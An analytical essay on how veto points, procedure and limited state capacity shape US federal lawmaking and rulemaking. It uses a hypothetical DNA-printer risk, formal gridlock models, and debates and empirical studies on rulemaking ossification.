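# Veto points, procedure and state capacity in the United States, and the federal response to new technology risks

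## The argument and the path from a new risk to a federal rule

The federal government of the United States makes binding policy mainly in two ways. Congress passes statutes, and federal agencies issue rules under them. Both processes have many stages, and at most of them somebody can stop or slow the process. Some of these obstacles, such as the president's veto, come from the Constitution. Congress, presidents and courts added many others later, usually because they distrusted whoever was about to act.

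A number of scholars and reformers now argue that there are too many obstacles to federal action. New technologies are a particularly hard test of this argument, because a new risk may lack the statute and agency that an old one usually has. The argument combines three claims that people tend to make together, though each could be true without the others.

The execution claim is that veto points and procedure have weakened the federal government's ability to carry out what it decides. The unilateral-action claim is that this weakness pushes presidents to act alone, so it depends on the execution claim. The coordination claim is that agencies work together badly on problems that span their jurisdictions, which could be true even in a government where nobody had a veto. Farber and O'Connell (2014), in *The Lost World of Administrative Law*, point out that American administrative law assumes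 a single agency carrying out a statute, and that modern government often doesn't work that way.

### Three terms

A veto point is a stage at which some actor can stop or indefinitely delay a government decision. Ellen Immergut used the idea in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990), a study of why some West European governments had managed to "socialize" medicine. An American example is the harbour at Oakland, California, which the port planned in the 1970s to dredge for larger container ships. The Army Corps of Engineers, two federal wildlife agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and their state counterparts all had to approve, and opponents challenged one plan after another in court. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the cost first estimated. Francis Fukuyama, who tells the story in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest,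 2013), calls a system with too many veto points a vetocracy.

Proceduralism is reliance on required steps, records and reviews to make government action legitimate. In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Bagley (2019) uses the word for all the formal legal obstacles an agency must clear to complete an action, whether good or bad. For example, the Defense Department's main framework for buying weapons has grown from seven pages to more than 2,000, according to Pahlka and Greenway (2024) in *The How We Need Now*. They add that the department admits it often receives equipment that is already obsolete. This growth doesn't prove that the added pages caused the delay, since weapons have also become more complicated.

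State capacity is a government's ability to achieve its goals. Pahlka and Greenway give a small example. Congress passed a law to pay doctors more for better care of Medicare patients, and exempted doctors who saw very few of them. The agency in charge first read the exemption so literally that every practice would have had to report a full year of data just to prove that it didn't have to report. People at the agency and at the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, prevented this. The outcome depended on whether the government had staff who could see the problem, not on anyone's veto.

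That last case matters because a government can fail for lack of people or money as easily as for lack of permission. A veto point gives someone the power to block action. A procedure may take months of work even if it gives nobody that power. An agency without engineers will be slow even if it faces neither. The remedy for a veto point is to change who must agree, for a slow procedure to cut steps, and for a staff shortage to hire.

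### From bill to statute

Suppose a dozen companies start selling a cheap desktop machine that prints DNA to order, and biologists warn that a buyer could use one to make a dangerous virus. Officials want every manufacturer to build sequence screening into the machine and report attempts to bypass it. No statute clearly covers the machine, so they ask Congress to pass one.

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. If the chair does nothing, the bill usually goes no further. Committees are meant to let members who know the subject test a proposal and hear in public from agencies, industry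 and citizens. This process suits the DNA printer poorly because the Speaker of the House refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, and each committee may work only on its own part.

The majority party's leaders decide what comes up on the House floor. They can use a quick procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority has nine of the thirteen seats, to set terms for an ordinary majority vote. If they choose neither, the bill normally dies. This arrangement protects the majority's ability to get through its business, and the House is fast by the standards of Congress.

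The Senate is the best-known obstacle to passing a bill. Its rules don't let a simple majority end debate on a bill, so a minority can filibuster, or use delay to prevent a final vote. To end debate, sixteen senators must sign a motion, and three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 senators, must vote for it two session days later. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. Most bills face this process at least twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*: once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. Opponents often don't have to make long speeches, because the prospect of a filibuster can persuade the majority leader not to bring up a bill, or its sponsors to accept changes they dislike.

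Defenders reply that the threshold encourages debate and gives the minority party some power, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). In August 2026, President Trump was pressing Senate Republicans to drop the rule to pass a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Democrats then won the Senate in November and will hold 56 seats from January, four short of the threshold. They too disagree among themselves about whether to drop the rule. A simple majority can in effect override the Senate's rules, and majorities have already lowered the threshold for nominations. The minority therefore still has a veto over bills because majorities have chosen not to remove it.

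Abolishing the filibuster might achieve little for now, because removing one veto point helps only if bills can get past the next. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), a commentary in Independent Voter News, observes that the president could still veto what the Senate passed, so even a sweeping reform might change nothing until 2029.

Once both chambers have passed identical text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. The veto protects the presidency and the public against a hasty legislature. An override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber and is rare, so Congress usually bargains with the president beforehand.

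The DNA-printer law now exists, but it doesn't fund its own enforcement. The money comes from separate appropriations, which must get past the same two chambers and the same president. Congress can refuse to fund new staff or forbid the department to spend anything on writing the rule. This step protects Congress's control over public money. Two causes of weakness, veto points and limited state capacity, can overlap here, since an agency may lack biologists because a group of senators blocked a spending bill.

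### From statute to rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) makes notice-and-comment rulemaking the default method. An agency publishes a draft, takes public comment, responds to it and publishes the final rule. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes these steps. Presidents and Congress have added others since 1946.

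The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the president's Office of Management and Budget, usually reviews the draft rule before the public sees it. President Reagan gave OIRA this job in 1981, and Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, still governs the reviews. An agency must submit any "significant" rule, including any that raises novel legal or policy issues. A first rule on a new technology almost always does. OIRA has up to 90 days, which officials can extend, and an agency generally needs its approval to proceed. In 2025 President Trump extended the review to independent regulatory agencies, which earlier presidents had left out, and told agencies to remove ten existing rules for each new one.

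According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025), the review is meant to keep rules in line with the president's policy, check the agency's analysis of costs and benefits, and bring in other departments with a stake in the subject. So the review that delays the DNA rule may also be how the health department learns what Commerce is planning. People could reasonably disagree about whether to keep it, depending on whether they care more about speed or coordination. Reviews may also be slow because OIRA has fewer staff, rather than because the procedure is flawed. It had the equivalent of 90 full-time staff in 1981 and 55 in 2023.

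The duty to report incidents falls under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions needs OIRA's clearance, even if answering is voluntary. Congress meant to protect businesses and individuals from excessive federal paperwork, and OIRA checks whether the information is necessary and useful in practice. Most agencies allow six to nine months for clearance, according to the government handbook *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, although they can do other work in the meantime. Each approval lasts at most three years.

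This is a veto point in theory because OIRA can refuse requests, but it approves the vast majority, so the burden is mostly time and effort. The approval rate does not show how many useful questions agencies never tried to ask. The Niskanen Center's *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues that review helps with only a small fraction of information collections and proposes waivers for some of the rest.

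Then the agency publishes the draft and takes comments, typically for at least 30 days, to give the public a say in law that unelected officials are writing. Nobody can stop the rule at this stage, but the agency must consider the comments and respond to them. A manufacturer that files a long technical objection is also preparing its lawsuit.

The final rule goes back to OIRA, appears in the Federal Register with the agency's reasons, and in most cases can't take effect for another 30 days. Congress can protect its authority over power it has delegated by overturning the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which gives the Senate a fast-track procedure. If OIRA used its full 90 days twice and the agency allowed the usual 30 for comments, the waiting periods would total 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule, study its costs or respond to comments.

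Finally, a company that the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. These lawsuits protect people against officials who go beyond the law or can't explain their decisions. Courts can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably.

### What two court doctrines changed

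For forty years, judges who found a statute ambiguous accepted an agency's reading as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may consider the agency's view but needn't defer to it. Courts still respect an agency's discretion where Congress has clearly granted it, and they still defer more to agencies' findings of fact.

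Under the major questions doctrine, a court won't accept that an agency has power over a matter of vast economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted that power. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in 2022 to reject the Obama administration's climate rule for power plants.

If Congress never passed the DNA printer bill, a department might try to stretch an old statute on hazardous products to cover the machine. Before *Loper Bright* in 2024, a reasonable reading of the statute was enough, but now the department needs the reading that a judge thinks best. If the rule would reshape an industry, it may also need explicit words in the statute, and statutes seldom contain explicit words about machines that nobody had invented when Congress wrote them. The doctrines' defenders want this result because they think elected legislators should settle large questions. In practice,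 the department often has to go back to Congress and its many veto points. Pahlka and Greenway are more hopeful about *Loper Bright* and think it may weaken some of the resistance to reform.

### Shorter routes

Presidents and departments can avoid these obstacles through unilateral executive action, which means taking a binding or effectively binding step without a new statute or ordinary rulemaking.

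An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set agencies to work the same day. It can't appropriate money or give an agency powers that neither a statute nor the Constitution provides, and the next president can revoke it. Even so, White House review of rules has rested on executive orders since 1981 because each president has found it useful.

Emergency powers let a president act on private business directly. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and freeze property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in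 *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, according to King, Farah and Clark (2026) in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. So the doctrine can restrain presidents as well as agencies, though importers had been paying the tariffs for most of a year before the ruling. The act would be hard to use against an American machine sold to American buyers, because a president would have little foreign threat to cite.

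Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals at home. The APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, so this route is quick. Commerce can also notify a single company that it now needs a licence, using what specialists call an is-informed letter. Its June 2026 letter about models from the AI developer Anthropic shows how broadly it can use this power, though export controls still don't cover a sale from one American to another.

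The government can also attach conditions to what it buys, since the APA exempts contracts too. For example, a federal laboratory could refuse to buy any DNA printer that lacks a sequence check. Such a condition binds only firms that want the business, and it burdens the buyer. San Francisco tried something similar in 2017, when it stopped doing business with states whose laws it disapproved of. Pahlka and Greenway report that staff filed 538 waivers in one year, prices rose, and none of the 30 states on the list had changed its laws by the time the city repealed the ban seven years later.

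A voluntary agreement with the makers needs no legal authority and could be ready within weeks. But it carries no penalty unless another law imposes one, a company can leave at any time, and the firm most likely to cause harm may never sign.

An agency can also shorten ordinary rulemaking through the good-cause exemption, which lets it issue a final rule at once if the usual process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Opponents can still sue, and they will probably first challenge the agency's claim of good cause.

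### What would count as evidence

If the execution claim is right, then among agencies with similar staff and money, those facing more vetoes and steps should have more delays and failures. Rules that sit for long periods at identifiable stages would support the claim, as would projects that sped up after Congress removed a requirement. The claim would be weaker if the slow agencies turned out to be the understaffed ones, if officials finished quickly whenever their superiors cared enough, or if governments with fewer veto points did no better at the same task. A count of delays is also an imperfect measure of failure, because stopping a bad rule is a success.

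If the unilateral-action claim is right, presidents should act alone more often when Congress is deadlocked or hostile, and after the ordinary route has failed. The tariffs fit this badly because Trump's party held both chambers in 2025, though the Senate's 60-vote threshold may have made a bill look hopeless. Export controls are weak evidence either way, because statutes have long let presidents impose them quickly, and a president who faced no obstacles would use those statutes too.

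The coordination claim gains support only if shared tasks go wrong more often than comparable tasks within one agency, or go wrong in ways that a single agency could have avoided. People often leave out this comparison. Without it, audits that find duplicated work, gaps or nobody in charge of a shared problem are weak evidence, because single agencies also duplicate work and lose track of who is responsible.

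## Theories of blocked government and of presidents who act alone

The claims about execution and unilateral action depend on theories about who can block whom. Some of these theories are small mathematical models that can be worked through with numbers, and they deal with how Congress or a president chooses a policy. Lawyers and former officials have made separate arguments about what happens afterwards, when an agency has to carry the policy out.

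### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) proposed comparing governments by their veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change. This makes it easier to compare countries that the usual categories handle awkwardly, such as the United States, with its president, two chambers and two parties, and Denmark, with its one-chamber parliament and many parties. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each body is more united internally. Two bodies that want the same thing count as one, so listing every stage in Congress exaggerates the obstacles when like-minded people control most of them.

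Tsebelis, in *Veto Players*, calls the result policy stability. Lenders and investors can trust the promises of a government that can't easily change its policies, but such a government may adapt slowly when circumstances change. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* argues that countries don't have to choose between credibility and adaptability. Politicians who expect to deal with each other for years can make lasting bargains and still adjust them, so some countries may be both more credible and more adaptable than others. If that is right, the number of veto players matters less than whether they can rely on each other's promises.

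### The gridlock interval

Americans often blame gridlock on divided government, in which one party holds the White House and the other holds Congress. Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* that divided government has little effect on gridlock, because gridlock is also normal when one party controls both. In his account, the pivotal vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority.

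*Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020) sets out the model for students in a few steps. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or leaves the law unchanged. The senator whose vote would end a filibuster decides whether the bill goes forward. The president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto. Each player prefers the policy closest to their own position on a single line.

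Suppose the line measures how freely people may make dangerous biological material, from 0 (a total ban) to 100 (no rules at all). One senator stands at each whole number from 1 to 100, so the median is at about 50. The president stands at 20 and wants tight rules. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so a bill that tightens the rules needs every senator from 1 to 60. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes, so a bill that loosens the rules against the president's wishes needs every senator from 34 to 100.

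Suppose the existing law is at 50. A proposal to tighten it to 45 would leave the senator at 60 and the 40 senators beyond worse off, and those 41 can sustain a filibuster. If a bill would loosen it to 55, the president vetoes the bill, and the senator at 34 and the 33 senators below uphold the veto. The same reasoning applies to any law between 34 and 60, so no winning coalition can change a policy in this range, which is called the gridlock interval.

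Congress can change a law outside the interval, but it cannot always move the law all the way to 50. It can move a law at 75 to 50, because the senator at 60 is closer to 50 than to 75. It can move a law at 65 only to 55, because any bill below 55 would leave that senator worse off than the current law does. The model therefore predicts large changes to extreme policies and none to moderate ones.

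### When the world moves and the law doesn't

The law at 50 might have worked by making a few DNA suppliers screen their orders. When desktop DNA printers arrive, buyers no longer need those suppliers. The law hasn't changed, but it now has the effect that a law at 58 would have had before the printers arrived. Political scientists call this drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) defines it as a change in a policy's results that occurs because nobody updated the policy to suit new circumstances.

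Congress can't move the result back. The president and 53 senators prefer 50 to 58, but a bill needs 60 votes. Even a bill that tightened the rules by one point would get only 57, because the senators from 58 upwards prefer the result where it is. If the printers had shifted the result to 70, however, the senator at 60 would have accepted a return to 50. The model therefore implies that a technology with a moderate effect can do lasting damage to a policy, because only a drastic effect leads to a new law. It assumes that everybody can see how far the result has moved, which is rarely true of a new technology. Senators may disagree for years about whether the result is at 58 or 70.

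Brady and Volden, whose *Revolving Gridlock* uses a theory close to Krehbiel's, argue that the minimum wage followed this pattern. In 1977 Congress scheduled increases that took the wage to $3.35 an hour. After 1980 liberal senators could filibuster any cut, and President Reagan would have vetoed any further increase. Inflation reduced what $3.35 could buy, which suited conservatives who had wanted a lower wage. Congress did not raise the wage again until 1989, under another Republican president, after its purchasing power had fallen too far for most members to accept.

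The same history shows a weakness in the model. In 1988 Republicans filibustered an increase partly because 25 of Reagan's judicial nominees were waiting for the Senate to act, and they hoped to trade one for the other. The vote to end the filibuster fell seven short. The model places policies on a single line, so it can't represent such a trade. Magazinnik lists other simplifications: the model has no parties, no interest groups and no local spending projects that leaders can hand out to win votes, and it assumes that members can freely amend a bill. Leaders can keep a bill off the floor even if it would pass, so the model may understate gridlock. But trades and local projects can also get a bill through that the model predicts will fail.

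### When the president moves first

Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, asked what happens if the president can change policy first and leave Congress to respond. Howell made the idea the basis of his later work on the presidency. Their model has one chamber and no filibuster, but the numbers above lead to the same result with a filibuster.

The president would like to move the policy from 58 to 20. If he did, the senator at 34 would be 14 points from the new policy and would support any bill that brought it closer to 34. Congress could therefore override a veto and set the policy at almost 48. If he moved it to 30, Congress could set it at almost 38. But if he stops at 34, the senator there already has their preferred policy and won't vote for any change. No override can then succeed, so the policy stays at 34 even though 54 senators would prefer 58.

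A president who could only sign or veto bills would do much worse. If the old law were at 24, Congress could move it to 44 over his veto. If he can act alone, he can bring it back to 34 and hold it there. He doesn't get everything he wants in either case, which is why Moe and Howell say presidents have to act with some moderation.

A narrower interval would shrink this power only if it narrowed at the president's end. If senators' views were closer together, so that the senator needed for an override stood at 44, the president could move policy no further than 44. If 60 votes were enough to override a veto, he could reach 41. Abolishing the filibuster would narrow the interval at the other end, to between 34 and 50. Congress could then repair the drift from 58 by itself, but the president could still take the policy to 34.

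The model also gives less support than people often assume to the claim that gridlock drives presidents to act alone. A president at 20 would want to move the policy to 34 even if Congress could legislate easily. A divided Congress protects his order from reversal, but it need not be why he issues it. Moe and Howell think presidents seek power anyway, because they want a strong legacy and the public holds them responsible for far more than they can control. On that view, making it easier to pass laws would help Congress reverse presidents' orders but would not make presidents less eager to issue them. Studies that test the theory by counting orders have produced conflicting results.

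Foster (2020), in *Anticipating unilateralism*, raised a different problem, which is that members of Congress can see a president's action coming. A senator who filibusters a bill to move policy from 58 back to 50 doesn't protect 58 if the president is about to impose 34, so the gridlock interval can't by itself explain why Congress fails to legislate. Foster suggests that members may willingly give up authority to avoid attacks from voters or interest groups over a hard decision, in which case some apparent blockage is a choice.

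Moe and Howell acknowledge that their model omits Congress's power to limit presidents by statute and the courts' power to strike down what presidents do. They expected neither to restrain presidents much, but the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs is evidence that courts sometimes do. In their view, the largest omission is how hard it is for Congress to defend its own power, which makes presidents look weaker in the model than they are. Members of Congress gain little at home by defending the institution, so they judge an order by its effect on their own voters. To reverse the order, they must get a bill through every veto point, and the president can stop it by winning at any one of them. Historically, Congress has overridden about 7 percent of vetoes.

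In the model, the president can also set policy at any point on the line, although in practice he couldn't enforce some of those policies without inspectors whom only Congress can fund.

### Why a divided Congress might hand over power

Drift affects both sides, because nobody knows which way the world will move. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) shows that this uncertainty can lead senators who otherwise disagree to give authority to an agency.

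The model has two periods, and the law delivers 50 in the first. Conditions then change, with an equal chance of moving the result to 58 or 42, and Congress can't correct either one. Each player's loss in a period is the square of the distance between the result and what that player wants, so large misses count much more than small ones. The senator at 60 loses 100 in the first period and an average of 164 in the second, for a total of 264. If Congress instead lets an agency adjust the rules to keep the result at 50, both senators are better off, because the total loss falls from 264 to 200 for the senator at 60 and from 576 to 512 for the senator at 34. The bargain works for any agency whose own preferred result is between about 48.5 and 51.

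Congress could get the same benefit by promising to correct the law later, but nobody would believe the promise. Once the result had moved to 58, the senator at 60 would be happy with it and would block the correction. The agency doesn't need that senator's help because it already has the authority, and taking that authority away would require the same large majority that Congress can't assemble. So in this model the filibuster and the veto protect the government's ability to adapt, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about them.

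The bargain is fragile, though. The range of acceptable agencies is only two and a half points wide, and the model assumes that an agency has fixed preferences of its own. An agency that followed a president at 20 would be far outside the range, and the senator at 60 would refuse to give it any authority. President Trump's decision in 2025 to put independent agencies under White House review should therefore make senators who disagree with the president less willing to delegate. The major questions doctrine is another obstacle, because the model requires Congress to grant broad authority before anyone knows how it will be used, and the courts now require Congress to authorize major actions clearly. Callander and Krehbiel also found that when Congress can attach limits to the authority, the members who write the bill use them to gain at their colleagues' expense, so the adjustment is usually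 incomplete.

Change may also hurt everyone at once. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* assumes that policies fit the world worse as technology and society change, and concludes that this overturns the usual account of gridlock. If DNA printers made the old screening law useless but companies still had to pay for it, the senators at 34 and 60 could both gain from a new one.

All these models assume that an agency can deliver whatever policy somebody chooses, and in Callander and Krehbiel's model the agency adjusts its rules instantly and without using any resources. None allows for a policy that fails because the agency took six years to finish the rule or had no staff who understood the technology.

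### Procedure and the people who apply it

Francis Fukuyama uses the term vetocracy for a system in which, he thinks, the same checks make it hard both to pass laws and to carry them out. *The Secular Decline of the American State* (Sitaraman 2025) describes his view that officials perform badly without some freedom to use their judgment, but stop answering to the public when they have too much. In this account, Americans distrust the state and tend to give officials too little freedom. His argument includes no way to measure how much would be right.

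Bagley begins his argument about procedure by asking why Democrats rarely propose removing steps from rulemaking. Republicans in Congress have long proposed bills that would add steps, and Democrats oppose them because the steps would delay rules on pollution or worker safety. By the same logic, removing existing steps might speed up those rules.

His history of how the steps piled up, each sounding reasonable on its own, helps explain why. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required little of agencies. In the 1960s and 1970s, liberal lawyers came to fear that agencies served industry, while conservatives feared that agencies would be too hard on it, so both wanted courts to watch them more closely. Judges began to require detailed notices and answers to every important comment. Congress added laws on open records and open meetings, and in the 1990s it required agencies to study how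 their rules affect small businesses and local governments.

Bagley thinks lawyers accept all this because of two beliefs. One is that procedure makes agencies legitimate, since they make rules, enforce them and judge disputes, powers that the Constitution seems to separate. He replies that agencies have done all three since the first Congress, and that "a crisis that endures is not a crisis". He also argues that the public respects agencies that are capable, prompt and fair, and that long procedures can make an agency look slow and careless. Jeffrey Pojanowski, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, points to its evidence that the Federal Reserve and the Defense Department are among the most respected agencies and the least bound by procedure. That evidence is suggestive at best, because people may admire the military for reasons unrelated to administrative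 law, and the department's weapons buying involves a lot of procedure.

The other belief is that procedure prevents capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Anyone may comment on a rule or sue over it, but doing so takes money, time and expertise, and companies usually have more of these than patients or tenants do. Agencies that expect a lawsuit also divert effort from enforcement to building a defensible record. Bagley therefore thinks some protections against capture make it worse. He adds that procedure favours inaction, because a company can challenge a new rule far more easily than the public can challenge a decision not to enforce an old one.

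He describes the choice of procedures as a trade-off between efficiency, legal rights and accountability, and doesn't claim that all procedure is harmful. He admits that there is little good evidence on how most procedures affect this trade-off. His argument is strongest as a reason to stop assuming that a procedure works. Estimating how much time procedures add requires separate studies of how long rulemaking takes.

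In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) argues that much of the trouble begins after a law is written. She uses "cascade of rigidity" to describe how a flexible law becomes rigid as it passes down the hierarchy. Her main example is a federal information security law that lets teams choose, from about 300 security measures, the ones that suit their software. In practice agencies often make teams use all 300, which can add months or years and takes time away from testing. Several layers of managers have to approve the software, and most of them can't judge which measures matter. They risk blame for requiring too few measures, but not for requiring too many.

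Hiring works in a similar way. In 2017 a technology team at the Pentagon held a contest to find security flaws, and Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers. When he applied for a job, a personnel officer didn't recognize the skills on his résumé and rejected him. He was told to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then apply again. Senior officials had to step in several times before the Pentagon hired him. The law allows experts to assess other experts, though many people in government think it doesn't. The government's personnel office has tested the practice with good results.

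Pahlka expected the same thing to happen with the government's own use of AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered safeguards that included public consultation, studies of the effects on different groups, and a right to opt out. She thought each was sensible on paper. But the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and the order seemed to let people opt out of having a machine read their envelopes. She also describes an official who told health researchers that they couldn't use "algorithms", a word that covers most calculations. Officials corrected that mistake, and Pahlka doesn't report that the Postal Service ever stopped using its machines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before her forecast could be tested for long.

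Pahlka chose her cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often the cascade happens. They do help separate procedure from state capacity. In both the security and hiring cases, the law already allowed something better, but the government lacked staff with the knowledge and authority to use it. She draws the same conclusion about AI. She thinks safe use will depend much more on the government's competence than on how tight its rules are, and that agencies have too many people checking technical work and too few doing it.

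### In defence of procedure

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in the 1980s that elected politicians use procedure to control agencies. Members of Congress can't watch every agency, and punishing one after a bad decision takes time and effort. So they write procedures that require an agency to announce its plans, hear from the groups Congress cares about and leave time for objections.

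In the worked example, Congress can't reverse a policy that an agency sets anywhere between 34 and 60, so members have good reason to want a warning before the agency acts. Removing procedures would therefore make government faster, but it would also move power from Congress to the agencies and the president. This argument explains why Congress adds procedures, but it doesn't show that they serve the public. A procedure that favours the groups who won in 1970 may protect them at everyone else's expense.

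Procedure also protects people against arbitrary power. Louis Jaffe, a scholar of administrative law, called court review psychologically necessary for any administrative system that claims to be legitimate. Jon Michaels, a more recent defender, wants agencies to follow strict procedures and courts to enforce them, because agencies combine powers that the Constitution divides. Procedure protects people who like existing rules as well as those who oppose new ones. In *State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety, the Supreme Court refused to review deregulation more leniently than new rules. Bagley knew that 2019 was an awkward time to make his case, because liberals were using administrative law to resist the Trump administration. He answered that administrative law would outlast Trump. Trump's return to office in 2025 makes that answer less convincing.

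Other lawyers accept much of Bagley's criticism but want a different remedy. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, thinks that Bagley explains what the law should require but not where to find the law that binds agencies now. She looks to the text of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act. Judges who kept to that text would have to drop many of the duties that courts have added since, but later statutes and White House review would remain in place. Pojanowski agrees with much of Bagley's argument but is more willing to require Congress to approve major rules, which would add a veto point. He expects opponents of big government to defend the extra procedures that Bagley criticizes as a second-best way to restrain it.

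Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes, in an essay for the Niskanen Center, think the problem goes deeper than administrative law. They draw on the political scientist Robert Kagan's study of the Oakland harbour dispute. No proceeding found that the plans for the dredged mud were dangerous, and some of it went into San Francisco Bay, where the port had first proposed to put it. Kagan argued that nobody had the authority to settle the question, so anyone who disliked a settlement could sue again. Burke and Barnes argue that Americans put up with this because they distrust the alternative, a powerful official who decides. If they are right, cuts to procedure won't last unless people come to trust whoever makes the decisions instead.

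### Sitaraman's fifteen causes

Sitaraman, a law professor, thinks that procedure and President Trump both get too much of the blame for the American state's loss of capacity. He argues that the loss has been going on since about 1970, under both parties, and he lists fifteen causes. One of them, the long American distrust of government, covers the veto points and red tape that Fukuyama describes. At least five others have little to do with procedure.

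Breaking an institution is easier than building one. An administration can fire experts in a week, but the next one may need years to replace them. Weakness also spreads, because states, charities and companies depend on federal programmes. Broken promises make partners wary too. After the government cancelled hundreds of contracts and grants in 2025, others may hesitate to sign new ones. Having many veto players should protect such promises, but the administration cancelled these agreements without asking Congress.

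Sitaraman also points out that a state has to grow to keep up with its population and economy. The U.S. population has more than doubled since the 1950s, and new industries have appeared, including technology platforms that have no dedicated regulator, but federal civilian employment has barely changed since Eisenhower was president. Presidents and members of Congress have little reason to fix this, because voters seldom reward good administration. The fifth cause is that both parties spent decades deregulating and contracting out public work, which in his view often raised costs and left the government with less expertise.

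This account fits new technologies well, since an agency that hasn't grown in seventy years is unlikely to have spare engineers. But flat employment is a rough measure of capacity. Computers let one official do work that used to take several, and contractors now do some of the rest, though Sitaraman thinks they are a poor substitute. He also doesn't rank the fifteen causes or estimate their effects, so his list can't show that staffing did more damage than procedure. He is doubtful about what supporters call the abundance agenda, a movement to clear away procedures so that government can build more. He expects it either to weaken the state in some other way or to fail because the other trends are too strong.

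## Statistical studies of how long federal rules take

Bagley admits that there is little good evidence on what most procedures do. Researchers know more about speed, because they have spent more than thirty years counting and timing rules to learn whether the steps that courts, presidents and Congress added after the 1960s have slowed agencies down.

Lawyers call the suspected slowing of rulemaking "ossification." McGarity (1992) made the best-known version of the claim in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, arguing that rulemaking had picked up so many extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews that its advantage over deciding matters case by case was no longer obvious. He also saw agencies starting to make policy in ways that gave the public less say. He objected to the added layers rather than to the basic 1946 model, which he praised in later Senate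 testimony for letting the public take part and making agencies explain themselves.

If he was right, rules should take longer as procedures accumulate, and agencies should issue fewer rules and look for ways to skip the process. Researchers have looked for all three effects, and their findings depend heavily on which rules they studied.

### Large samples

Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist there, ran the best-known tests of the ossification thesis. Their 2010 paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on every federal agency that was actively writing rules between 1983 and 2006. They concluded that the results "largely disconfirm" the thesis. Agencies issued a sizeable number of rules fairly quickly. Proposals that faced more procedural constraints seemed, if anything, to become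 final sooner, although this advantage shrank and perhaps reversed for proposals that had already been waiting a long time.

It seems odd that rules subject to more procedure should move faster. One possible reason is that an agency expecting a White House review or a lawsuit does most of the work before it publishes a proposal, so the time after publication looks short. Another is that agencies give their most important rules more attention. Only the second would be good news for agencies, and the finding fits either explanation.

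Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined the volume and speed of rulemaking from 1950 to 1990, a period that includes the years when courts and Congress tightened rulemaking requirements. They found only weak support for the thesis, which they said legal scholars had widely accepted without any serious empirical test.

The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes earlier studies with similar findings. In 1992, Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong analyzed 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules and found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. A 2000 study of rules that courts had sent back to agencies also cast doubt on the thesis. The article also explains that stories about single rules can't settle the matter, because a rule may stall during White House review when the agency itself is divided or unsure what it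 wants, and someone watching only that rule would blame the review.

The law professor Richard Pierce disputed the 2012 study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. In a longer reply, he objected to its data, its choice of years and its standard for what counts as slow. The objection about years has some merit, since a study that ends in 1990 can't show the effects of Executive Order 12866 or the analyses that Congress began to require later in the 1990s. But the 2010 study covers those years and reached a similar conclusion.

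Pierce's point about the standard is harder to answer, because a statistician can show that rules take 18 months rather than 12, but not whether 18 months is too long. Pierce would ask the people who know each agency's work, and he reports that a "veritable army" of them think ossification causes serious problems. Their testimony is biased, because they tend to remember the rules that got stuck. But they also know about the rules that an agency wanted and never started, which a count of published rules cannot include.

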